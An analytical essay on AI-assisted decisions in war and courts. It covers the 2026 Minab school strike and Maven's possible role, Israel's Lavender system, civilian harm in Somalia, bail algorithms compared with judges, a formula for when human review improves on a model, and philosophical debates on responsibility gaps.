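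We can estimate how long reviewers had. If k teams work in parallel for a period T, and each team examines one target at a time, the average time for each of N targets is

$$t = \frac{kT}{N}$$

The military has not published the number of teams, so the table gives figures for one, ten and fifty, assuming that all teams work around the clock and that every strike is on a separate target.

| Teams | First day (1,000 targets) | Average day (342 strikes) |
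| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The pace of the campaign is therefore consistent with anything from a glance to a fairly careful review. The average may also understate the time available, because several strikes can hit one target.

The pace of strikes reveals least about how carefully targets were checked on the first day, because the United States chose when to start the war and could examine fixed targets in advance. If a thorough check takes an analyst two hours, 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours of work, which 25 analysts could finish in ten eight-hour days. Review time is under more pressure later, when commanders want to strike targets that their forces have only just found. The Minab strike hit a fixed site on the first morning, so a lack of time to check targets that day cannot explain it.

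### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the same compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. The school's existence was also public, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

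In 2019, an American analyst flagged the changes. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors criticised the system's deficiencies in 2020.

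The New York Times reported that the military had used images about seven years old. If so, the images dated from around 2019, when the entrances and the play area were already visible, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at them closely, or people looked but trusted the label.

Central Command officers set the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. The software for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking again, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), which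 also draws on CNN, reports that the targets still went onto a strike list shortly before the attack. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, two sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Another safeguard, target vetting, was optional. In vetting, analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

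There were also fewer people to catch the error. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article openly hostile to the Trump administration, lists staffing cuts among the causes officials described to Bloomberg and says the Pentagon's civilian-protection office had been "gutted". But the shortage of targeting staff predates those cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

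Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. The fullest public account of the attack comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, an expert panel created by the UN Human Rights Council. Its report, quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), describes two hits a short time apart. The first was on the lower floor and the second on the upper one, to which children had gone. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore hit what the Americans had aimed at, and the error was in the choice of target.

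Counts of the dead differ. The mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, but his breakdown by occupation, as Shalev reports it, adds up to 155. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the total as 168, the figure Iranian state media reported, but Cohen reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. In March, Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

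The US military quickly learned that it had probably hit the school, but was slow to establish why. Analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all relevant imagery and intelligence, but according to Cohen, nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official replied that a separate investigation had superseded it. That investigation had produced a report by April, which Central Command kept. Cohen's sources say that Central Command also restricted access to interviews that could have helped other officers avoid similar mistakes while the war continued.

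### Human error or reliance on AI?

According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times in March that bombing the school was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the target had been selected. Albergotti's anonymous sources went further that month, saying that humans, not AI, were to blame. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that heavy reliance on AI was among the causes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. The UN mission published its findings the same month, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes its reasoning.

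| Account | What went wrong | AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary inquiry, March (The New York Times) | Officers used old data that nobody had double-checked | Officials blamed people in any case |
| Anonymous sources, March (Albergotti) | Analysts missed the changes or did not record them | None, and AI might have caught the error |
| CNN's sources, July (Cohen) | Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Targeting software carried the warnings |
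| Bloomberg on the Pentagon review, September (Chennamkulath) | Old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines | Heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems |
| UN mission, September (Reuters) | The US failed to verify its intelligence and acted recklessly | The finding does not depend on it |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than human analysts, and because even an internet search would have revealed the school. That is a good reason to run such a search, but apparently nobody did. AI could have prevented the strike if people had used it to check the site, but the same people may also have placed too much trust in the AI tools they did use. These sources also spoke just as the formal investigation was starting.

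Bloomberg's account has a better basis, because its sources took part in the Pentagon's review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But "heavy reliance" could mean several things. Maven may only have displayed an old entry that officers would also have found on a printed list. Reviewers may have assumed that somebody had verified any target shown in Maven, which would be automation bias. Or senior leaders may have expected Maven to make up for missing staff, and the people who approved the strike may have had no realistic chance to check it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and outsiders cannot tell which one the phrase refers to without seeing the review.

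If CNN's sources are right, the commanders did not simply defer to the software, because they accepted a wrong target in it but dismissed its correct warning that the information was old. More trust in the computer's alerts might have saved the school. But an alert is of little use to an officer if most targets in an outdated database carry one, and nobody has said how many of the first day's targets did.

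According to Reuters, the UN mission found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts don't mention this intelligence, but it could be consistent with a strike chosen from an old list of bases. Officers may have received a report that the commander was at the compound and then used the old entry to decide which buildings belonged to it. In that case, both the report and the entry needed checking, and a current satellite picture would have exposed only the problem with the entry.

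The mission called the attack indiscriminate and therefore a war crime, saying that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Its report does not bind any court, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. Shalev writes that Washington had not answered three letters from the investigators. The mission found no evidence of military use at the school, although Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. None of these legal arguments depends on whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

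Some critics blame the process rather than the tool. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. This argument is persuasive about how the error began, because a person, a spreadsheet and a language model would all have gone wrong starting from an entry that called the school a naval facility. The duty to check also existed long before Maven.

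This argument is less persuasive as a defence of how the military used Maven. If software lets planners prepare 1,000 targets instead of 100, the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each, unless the command hires more reviewers or starts earlier. The Pentagon was apparently cutting staff instead. The program can work as designed and still leave people less able to catch a bad entry. A slower campaign might not have spared the school, because reviewers had already missed the problem for about a decade.

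### What the public record leaves open

Nobody has shown that a language model was used in selecting this target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Even if he is right, AI could have been used in earlier steps. Bloomberg found that Maven recommended the site, but Maven contains much more than Claude, so the recommendation may not have involved a language model.

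If Claude played a part, it could have summarised the file on the compound or helped to rank it among other targets. A summary based on the old entry would probably have repeated that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, and might have seemed more certain than a database record with a date beside it. A language model could plausibly make a human error worse in this way, but it is only a hypothesis that this happened at Minab.

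The public also doesn't know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or whether the screen showed the age of the record. The answers would help determine whether that person trusted a machine or knew the data were old and went ahead. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

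### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The target at Minab was a building that people had misidentified. Israel's Lavender system marked people as suspected militants, and the dispute over it is about how carefully officers checked its output. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza. Lavender is not a language model, and neither is the Gospel, a related system that recommended buildings and other structures to attack.

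Abraham based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results, found them about 90% accurate and then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day and adding nothing beyond formal approval. By this account, the main check was confirming that the target was a man.

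Such a check could catch very few of the errors that mattered. It might reveal that a phone now belonged to a woman, but not that its male owner was a police officer, a militant's relative or someone who shared a militant's name. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per name, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

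The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal conditions. The officers were describing what they did, but the army mostly described its rules, which analysts can break under pressure or satisfy with a very quick look.

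The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of one stage, at which someone accepted a name as a target. Locating the person, estimating how many civilians would die and authorising the strike were further steps, so the figure is not the time Israel took to decide on each bombing. But if nobody at those later steps reconsidered whether the man was a militant, the whole decision about his status took 20 seconds.

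Abraham's report also seems to conflict with the experiments in which Israeli military personnel distrusted a targeting system's recommendations. Participants in an experiment can reject a recommendation without penalty, but according to Abraham's sources, officers in Gaza were under constant pressure to produce more targets and had approval from their superiors to adopt Lavender's lists. People who are wary of a machine may still follow its recommendations when their commanders expect them to.

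### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Single cases can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, attempts a broader comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven dates the arrival to December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased afterward and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it.

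Such a comparison is weak because much else changed at about the same time. The Trump administration had widened the military's authority to strike in Somalia earlier in 2017. The Intercept (2019) described a report in which Amnesty International blamed that broader authority for incidents such as the killing of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, a few weeks before Maven arrived.

The United States also increased its airstrikes in Somalia, from 48 during Barack Obama's eight years as president to 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. If every five strikes killed one civilian, with or without AI, Obama's average of six strikes a year would kill about one civilian a year, and 63 strikes would kill about 13. Recorded civilian deaths would therefore rise sharply after Maven arrived even if Maven had no effect on any strike.

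Dividing deaths by strikes would remove that problem but wouldn't account for the change in rules. Maven might have made each strike safer while the looser rules made it more dangerous, or Maven might have added to the danger. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that AI has made American strikes more humane, but it doesn't show that AI caused the extra harm either.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, whereas the US military has confirmed five. The Intercept (2020) warned that relaxed targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. The official figures include too few deaths for a researcher to detect any change.

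Shabibi's most telling evidence about how people used Maven comes from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly judged it hostile, so a test of the software's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success.

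To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare similar strikes from the same period, some with AI and some without. The number of AI-aided strikes is classified, and the military may not be able to tell which strikes used AI. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior US official had said at the time of the attack that the strikes used AI targeting, but when the reporters asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

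## When would following the model be better than human judgement?

Following the model is better than human judgement when the model is usually right in cases where a person disagrees with it, and the person can't tell when it is wrong. A reviewer in that position rejects more good answers than bad ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and bail hearings, and from systems that are not language models. It shows that human review helps in some settings and does harm in others.

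### How well do judges decide alone?

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Houston area. Each magistrate chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring money before release. A magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. Based on the study's models of how each magistrate decides, one pair would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

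The cases were similar only in the court's records, and the magistrates often knew facts that the records left out. The researchers had set aside about 18% of rulings that no simple rule could predict. They read 100 of these rulings, and every one involved either a recording error or information missing from the data. For instance, one defendant told the magistrate that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

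If two judges rule in opposite ways on identical cases, at least one is probably wrong, but judges who agree can also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at what defendants did after release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that Kleinberg's team simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning algorithm's. The algorithm could have reduced either crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, perhaps because it left out their day-to-day variation.

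Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) adds that the defendants whom judges released misbehaved 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have chosen if it had released the same share. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been charged with a violent felony. The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked, such as defendants' drug use.

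The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin, however, is evidence for human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimated that replacing the judge with the score in 1,891 cases would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The researchers also had Meta's language model Llama 3 decide the cases, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it saw only 12 recorded facts about each defendant, whereas the judge held a hearing.

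The results may conflict partly because the researchers made their comparisons differently. Angelova and her colleagues compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm wasn't penalised if its cut-off for release was too strict. In Wisconsin, the strict cut-off did count against the algorithm. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend holding too many of them.

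### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. They believed they were hitting an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) attributed the attack to human errors compounded by failures of process and equipment, and said fatigue had contributed. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had no access to it, according to the Press Herald.

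On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The team in Qatar that ordered it had made a series of assumptions over eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The Air Force's inspector general blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

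The published findings on these strikes mention no AI recommendation. So people can make terrible targeting mistakes without AI, but a language model may not have prevented these ones. The Kunduz crew needed something simpler, a list of protected sites on board, which the military now loads onto aircraft before take-off. In Kabul, a model might have suggested innocent explanations for what the team saw. But if the team had given it their assumptions, it might have repeated them with more confidence.

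It is also hard to say how often people make such mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. But that is a share of the strikes that went wrong, and to compare people with a model we would need to know what share of all strikes went wrong.

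### When does human review help?

Take yes-or-no cases in which the person and the model disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of these cases in which the model is right. Let *r* be how often the person follows the model when it is right, and *w* how often they follow it when it is wrong. The pair gets the right answer in a share of cases equal to

$$a \cdot r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

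Someone who always followed the model would be right in a share *a* of the cases. Review therefore helps only if

$$(1-a)(1-w) > a(1-r)$$

The person must correct the model more often than they wrongly overrule it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the same condition holds in a more general setting.

Suppose first that *a* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.5. In 100 disagreements, the model is right 90 times, and the reviewer accepts 72 of those answers. The model is wrong 10 times, and the reviewer catches five of the errors. Together they are right 77 times, but the model alone would have been right 90 times, so review makes the results worse.

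Now suppose that *a* = 0.7, *r* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.3. In 100 cases, the reviewer accepts 63 of the model's 70 right answers and catches 21 of its 30 errors. Review therefore raises the number of right answers from 70 to 84.

The second reviewer is better at telling good advice from bad, but has more errors to catch. The table shows how the two reviewers would do with better and worse models.

| Model right in disagreements | With the first reviewer | With the second reviewer |
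| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% | 88% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 89% |

The first reviewer starts to make decisions worse once the model is right in more than about 71% of disagreements. For the second, the threshold is 87.5%. If a court kept the same careful reviewer but switched to a better model, review could therefore begin to make its decisions worse.

If a reviewer is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, review makes decisions worse whenever the model is right in more than half of their disagreements. Some people seem to treat good and bad advice alike. In the Australian Army Research Centre simulations, 81 cadets decided when to shoot while seeing labels that imitated image-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to whether they decided correctly. But the researchers had warned the cadets that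 the labels might be inaccurate, and the cadets could also see the scene themselves.

Campagner and colleagues collected seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's advice and then made a final decision. None is described as using a language model. We can use their counts to work out *a*, *r* and *w* for each study. In one, medical staff read heart traces with a simulated AI system. In another, specialists judged video clips of bowel growths with a real AI tool.

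| In disagreements | Heart traces | Bowel clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right (*a*) | 68% | 42% |
| Clinician followed it when right (*r*) | 41% | 77% |
| Clinician followed it when wrong (*w*) | 14% | 36% |
| Pair right | 55% | 69% |

The clinicians reading heart traces were hard to mislead, but they rejected most of the machine's good advice. They still got 66% of all readings right with the machine, compared with 59% without it and 70% for the machine alone.

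In four of the seven studies, clinicians working with the machine did worse than the machine alone. In all four, they rejected right advice more than five times as often as they accepted wrong advice, so the main problem seems to have been too little trust. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

These studies fit a broader pattern found in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). People with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the stronger of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was stronger and to hurt when the AI was.

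Even when people know things that a model doesn't, that knowledge is hard to use. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Somebody who always knew whom to believe could have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%. The researchers' basic method for combining human and AI answers reached only 69.3%, partly because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

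Nobody has good estimates of all three numbers for language models in courts and military headquarters. Experiments on how often people follow wrong advice measure only *w*, and the results vary widely with the task. A model's overall accuracy is no substitute for *a*. The bowel tool was right in 73% of all cases but only 42% of its disagreements with the specialists.

### What the formula leaves out

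The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, the reviewer wrongly overrules the model 18 times and catches five of its errors. Suppose the reviewer is an officer, and in every disagreement the model recommends a strike and the officer objects. The officer then spares 18 lawful targets and prevents five wrongful strikes. Review is better than following the model if a wrongful strike is more than 3.6 times as bad as a missed target, and many people would consider a strike on a school far worse than that.

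Following the model may be safer when it recommends against a strike that the officer wants, even if the model is often wrong. This is an argument for letting either the officer or the model block a strike. Campagner and colleagues describe a rule of this kind for diagnosis, where a doctor confirms a disease only if the person and the machine agree.

Whether to follow a risk score in bail decisions also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad unnecessary cash bail would have to be, relative to a wrongful release, for the judge to be clearly preferable to the score. It had to be at least 1.63 times as bad when the risk was that a defendant would miss court, and at least 0.35 times as bad when the risk was violent crime. Below those values the evidence was unclear, and the score was not clearly better at any value they tested.

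Using the formula also requires knowing *a*. A model may do worse after a change in the law than it did on last year's cases, or worse in a war than in peacetime tests. A good reviewer can serve as insurance against this. In the table, using the second reviewer loses six points if the model turns out to be right in 95% of disagreements, but gains 30 points if it is right in only half. This is a strong reason to keep reviewers when a model is new to a task, and a weaker one after years of reliable feedback, which may never come in targeting and sentencing.

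An enemy can also lower *a* on purpose. Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines fooled an image-recognition system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed them. Litigants could similarly test arguments on the court's model until they find wording that works. People can be deceived too, but an opponent usually can't practise repeatedly on the actual judge.

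The formula covers only disagreements, so it leaves out cases in which the person and the model make the same mistake. In the study of heart traces, both were wrong at first in about a fifth of readings. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks if both relied on the same information. An officer and a model that have read the same mistaken report, for example, do not provide two independent opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this overlap in information, and people's failure to allow for it, help determine whether the person, the AI or the two together should decide.

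Finally, the formula counts errors without asking whether they are the same error. Imagine three judges who each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of one another. If they sit together and the majority decides, the court is wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If all three judges on a court adopt the answer of one model that is wrong 10% of the time, the court is wrong in 10% of cases. Judges share training and prejudices, so their errors are not fully independent, but a shared model removes much of the independence they have. An appeal is also less likely to correct an error if the higher court consults the same model.

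A shared model also concentrates its mistakes on particular people. If it misreads a rule about notice periods, every tenant who depends on that rule may lose, across thousands of cases, with no conflicting judgment to alert anyone. Crootof has a similar worry about targeting, where AI can spread the effects of bad data with unprecedented speed and scale. Once someone notices a shared mistake, a developer can correct it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with a thousand human judges.

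### Is accuracy enough?

Some people would object to the whole comparison because they think the state owes a defendant more than the decision most likely to be right. In their view, it also owes him a judgement by someone who hears him, gives reasons and can change their mind when challenged. Manchanda and colleagues, who do not advocate replacing judges, make part of this argument when they say that people are always needed for recourse, because an algorithm or its data may be wrong, or a case may be unusual.

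The Houston defendant who missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere shows why recourse matters. The missed date counted against him until he explained it to someone with the power to release him. But this argument for recourse is partly about accuracy, because hearing his explanation made a sound decision more likely. A language model, unlike a risk score, could also consider his explanation if someone typed it in.

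The rest of the objection would apply even if the model were never wrong. Jailing someone is an exercise of power over them, so they can reasonably demand that a person justify it to them and take responsibility for it. A model can produce a justification, but it has no conscience and can't be removed from office. On this view, even a civilian near a target, who can't be heard before a strike, is owed a decision by someone who has considered whether killing her is justified and whom others can hold to account.

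The best reply is that worse decisions harm people, even when humans make them. Suppose that judges wrongly jail 10 defendants in every 100, and a model would wrongly jail five. Keeping the judges would then mean wrongly jailing five more people, and knowing that a human made the mistake would be little comfort to them. Humans also chose the targets in Kunduz and Kabul, which did not help the people killed there.

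Human decisions are also often hard to challenge. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Pentagon's review of the Kabul strike found no violation of law and that the full report is classified. Crootof writes that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. It seems unfair to reject a model for lacking a safeguard that the human process also lacks.

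A court could also let a model make the first decision and give any defendant who objected a fresh hearing before a judge with full power to overturn the model's decision. Most people would then get the more accurate decision.

This reply is persuasive for small disputes in which a mistake is easy to reverse. It is less persuasive for bail, because a defendant who waits a week for a hearing can't get that week back. The hearing also does little good if the judge has already seen the model's answer and defers to it. The reply also depends on the model being more accurate, which the Wisconsin trial suggests we should not assume.

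The objection is much weaker when a model can only block the use of force or detention. If a model stops a strike, a civilian who survives as a result has no reason to complain that a machine made the decision. But soldiers whom the target later attacks might, so the model's accuracy would still matter.

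## Who answers for a decision shaped by a model?

In court, the lawyer who signs a filing answers for whatever a model put in it. People can appeal against a judge's ruling but can almost never sue the judge. In war, an officer who honestly follows a wrong recommendation has probably committed no war crime, though the state may still be responsible for the strike. Vendors and military contractors rarely answer to the people harmed. In practice, many of these gaps in responsibility come from legal rules and missing records, which people could fix, though some philosophers think that learning machines make a gap unavoidable.

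### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

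A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on experience that the maker did not choose and the user cannot inspect. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which proves costly. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this. If nobody had enough control, it is unjust to blame anybody. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

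Matthias's argument only partly fits language models. The connection strengths inside a deployed model usually stay fixed between updates, so the model does not drift with use as the lift does, although nobody can predict its answer to every prompt. A language model also usually advises a person who could check the answer. Matthias dismisses human checking as a solution because he is thinking of machines used where no expert is available, such as a program that diagnoses cancer in a remote area, but a judge's chambers has experts. His argument therefore applies mainly when the person approving an output cannot realistically check it.

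Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong target, or if it learned to make choices they could not foresee. The commander is not to blame if the aircraft chose the target itself, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since nobody is responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

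Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it would remain. A fighter pilot may rely on a display where software has already labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong, and leaves the question open. An officer who reads a model's summary of the intelligence is in much the same position as the pilot.

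### Someone chose to use it

The obvious reply is that a person decided to deploy the system. *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”* (Wood, 2024) argues that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for that decision and everything that follows from it. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) makes a similar point using Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers. Sparrow says that nobody is in control when children fight, but Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out.

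This reply is convincing when the people in charge knew that the system was unfit for the task. It is less convincing when they approved a well-tested tool that failed in a way nobody expected. Simpson and Müller propose assigning duties in advance, as we do for bridges. A regulator sets how reliable a bridge must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a bridge collapses because a seven-ton truck ignored its five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, it may be nobody's fault.

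Simpson and Müller accept that robots in war would leave a similar "blameworthiness gap", because some civilians would die in malfunctions that nobody had a duty to prevent. They consider this permissible only if the robots make war safer for civilians on the other side. Let r₁ be those civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and r₂ their risk from a force that includes robots. Then we need

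$$r_2 < r_1$$

and r₂ must also be as low as the technology allows. A lack of blame need not mean a lack of compensation. A company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, and still owe those patients something.

The scheme depends on a stated standard of reliability, which is hard to define for a language model that summarizes intelligence because its error rate changes with the task. A single bad summary is also little evidence that the model falls short of the standard, just as one hallucinating patient does not show that a drug causes too many hallucinations. Somebody would have to count errors over many uses to find out whether the model meets it.

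Another reply accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, attributes this view to Peter Königs and objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Even if he is right about what the term means, we still need to know what is missing in a particular case. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) draws on work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that distinguishes between having nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, and nobody in a position to prevent the harm. One of these can occur without the others. After a mistaken strike, for example, an army could give the families a full explanation even if no individual deserved punishment.

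### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room's information about the cooling water was misleading, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting under conditions other people had created.

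Elish also explains how rules can produce this result. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though software may fly it for most of the journey. Regulators treat the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, faulty software caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its maker. Elish suggests that the blame fell there because the technicians could not have known about the error, and because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them.

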